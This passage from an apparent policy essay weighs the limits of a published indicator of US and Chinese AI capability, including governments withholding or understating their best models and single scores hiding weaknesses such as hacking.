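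Governments are also unlikely to submit their best models. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that sees its lead as a defence has little reason to show its rival how large that lead is.

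The package reduces this problem because governments would provide ranges and dates instead of giving the rival access. A government could still refuse, or submit its second-best model. The indicator would then be a lower bound on that country's ability, and the publishers should label it as one. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that China had "things privately that are really, really good". A published series of Chinese scores wouldn't rule that out unless evaluators had access to the companies, and it could encourage false confidence.

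A single score can leave out what officials most need to know. Kimi K3's high general ranking, for example, did not reflect its weakness at hacking. Separate scores for each skill would solve this problem, but they would not show how widely an army or an economy uses AI, which may matter more than a few months' difference between the best models. Companies might also neglect skills that the indicator left out, so the institutes would have to add new tests regularly, even though each change would make results somewhat harder to compare with earlier ones.
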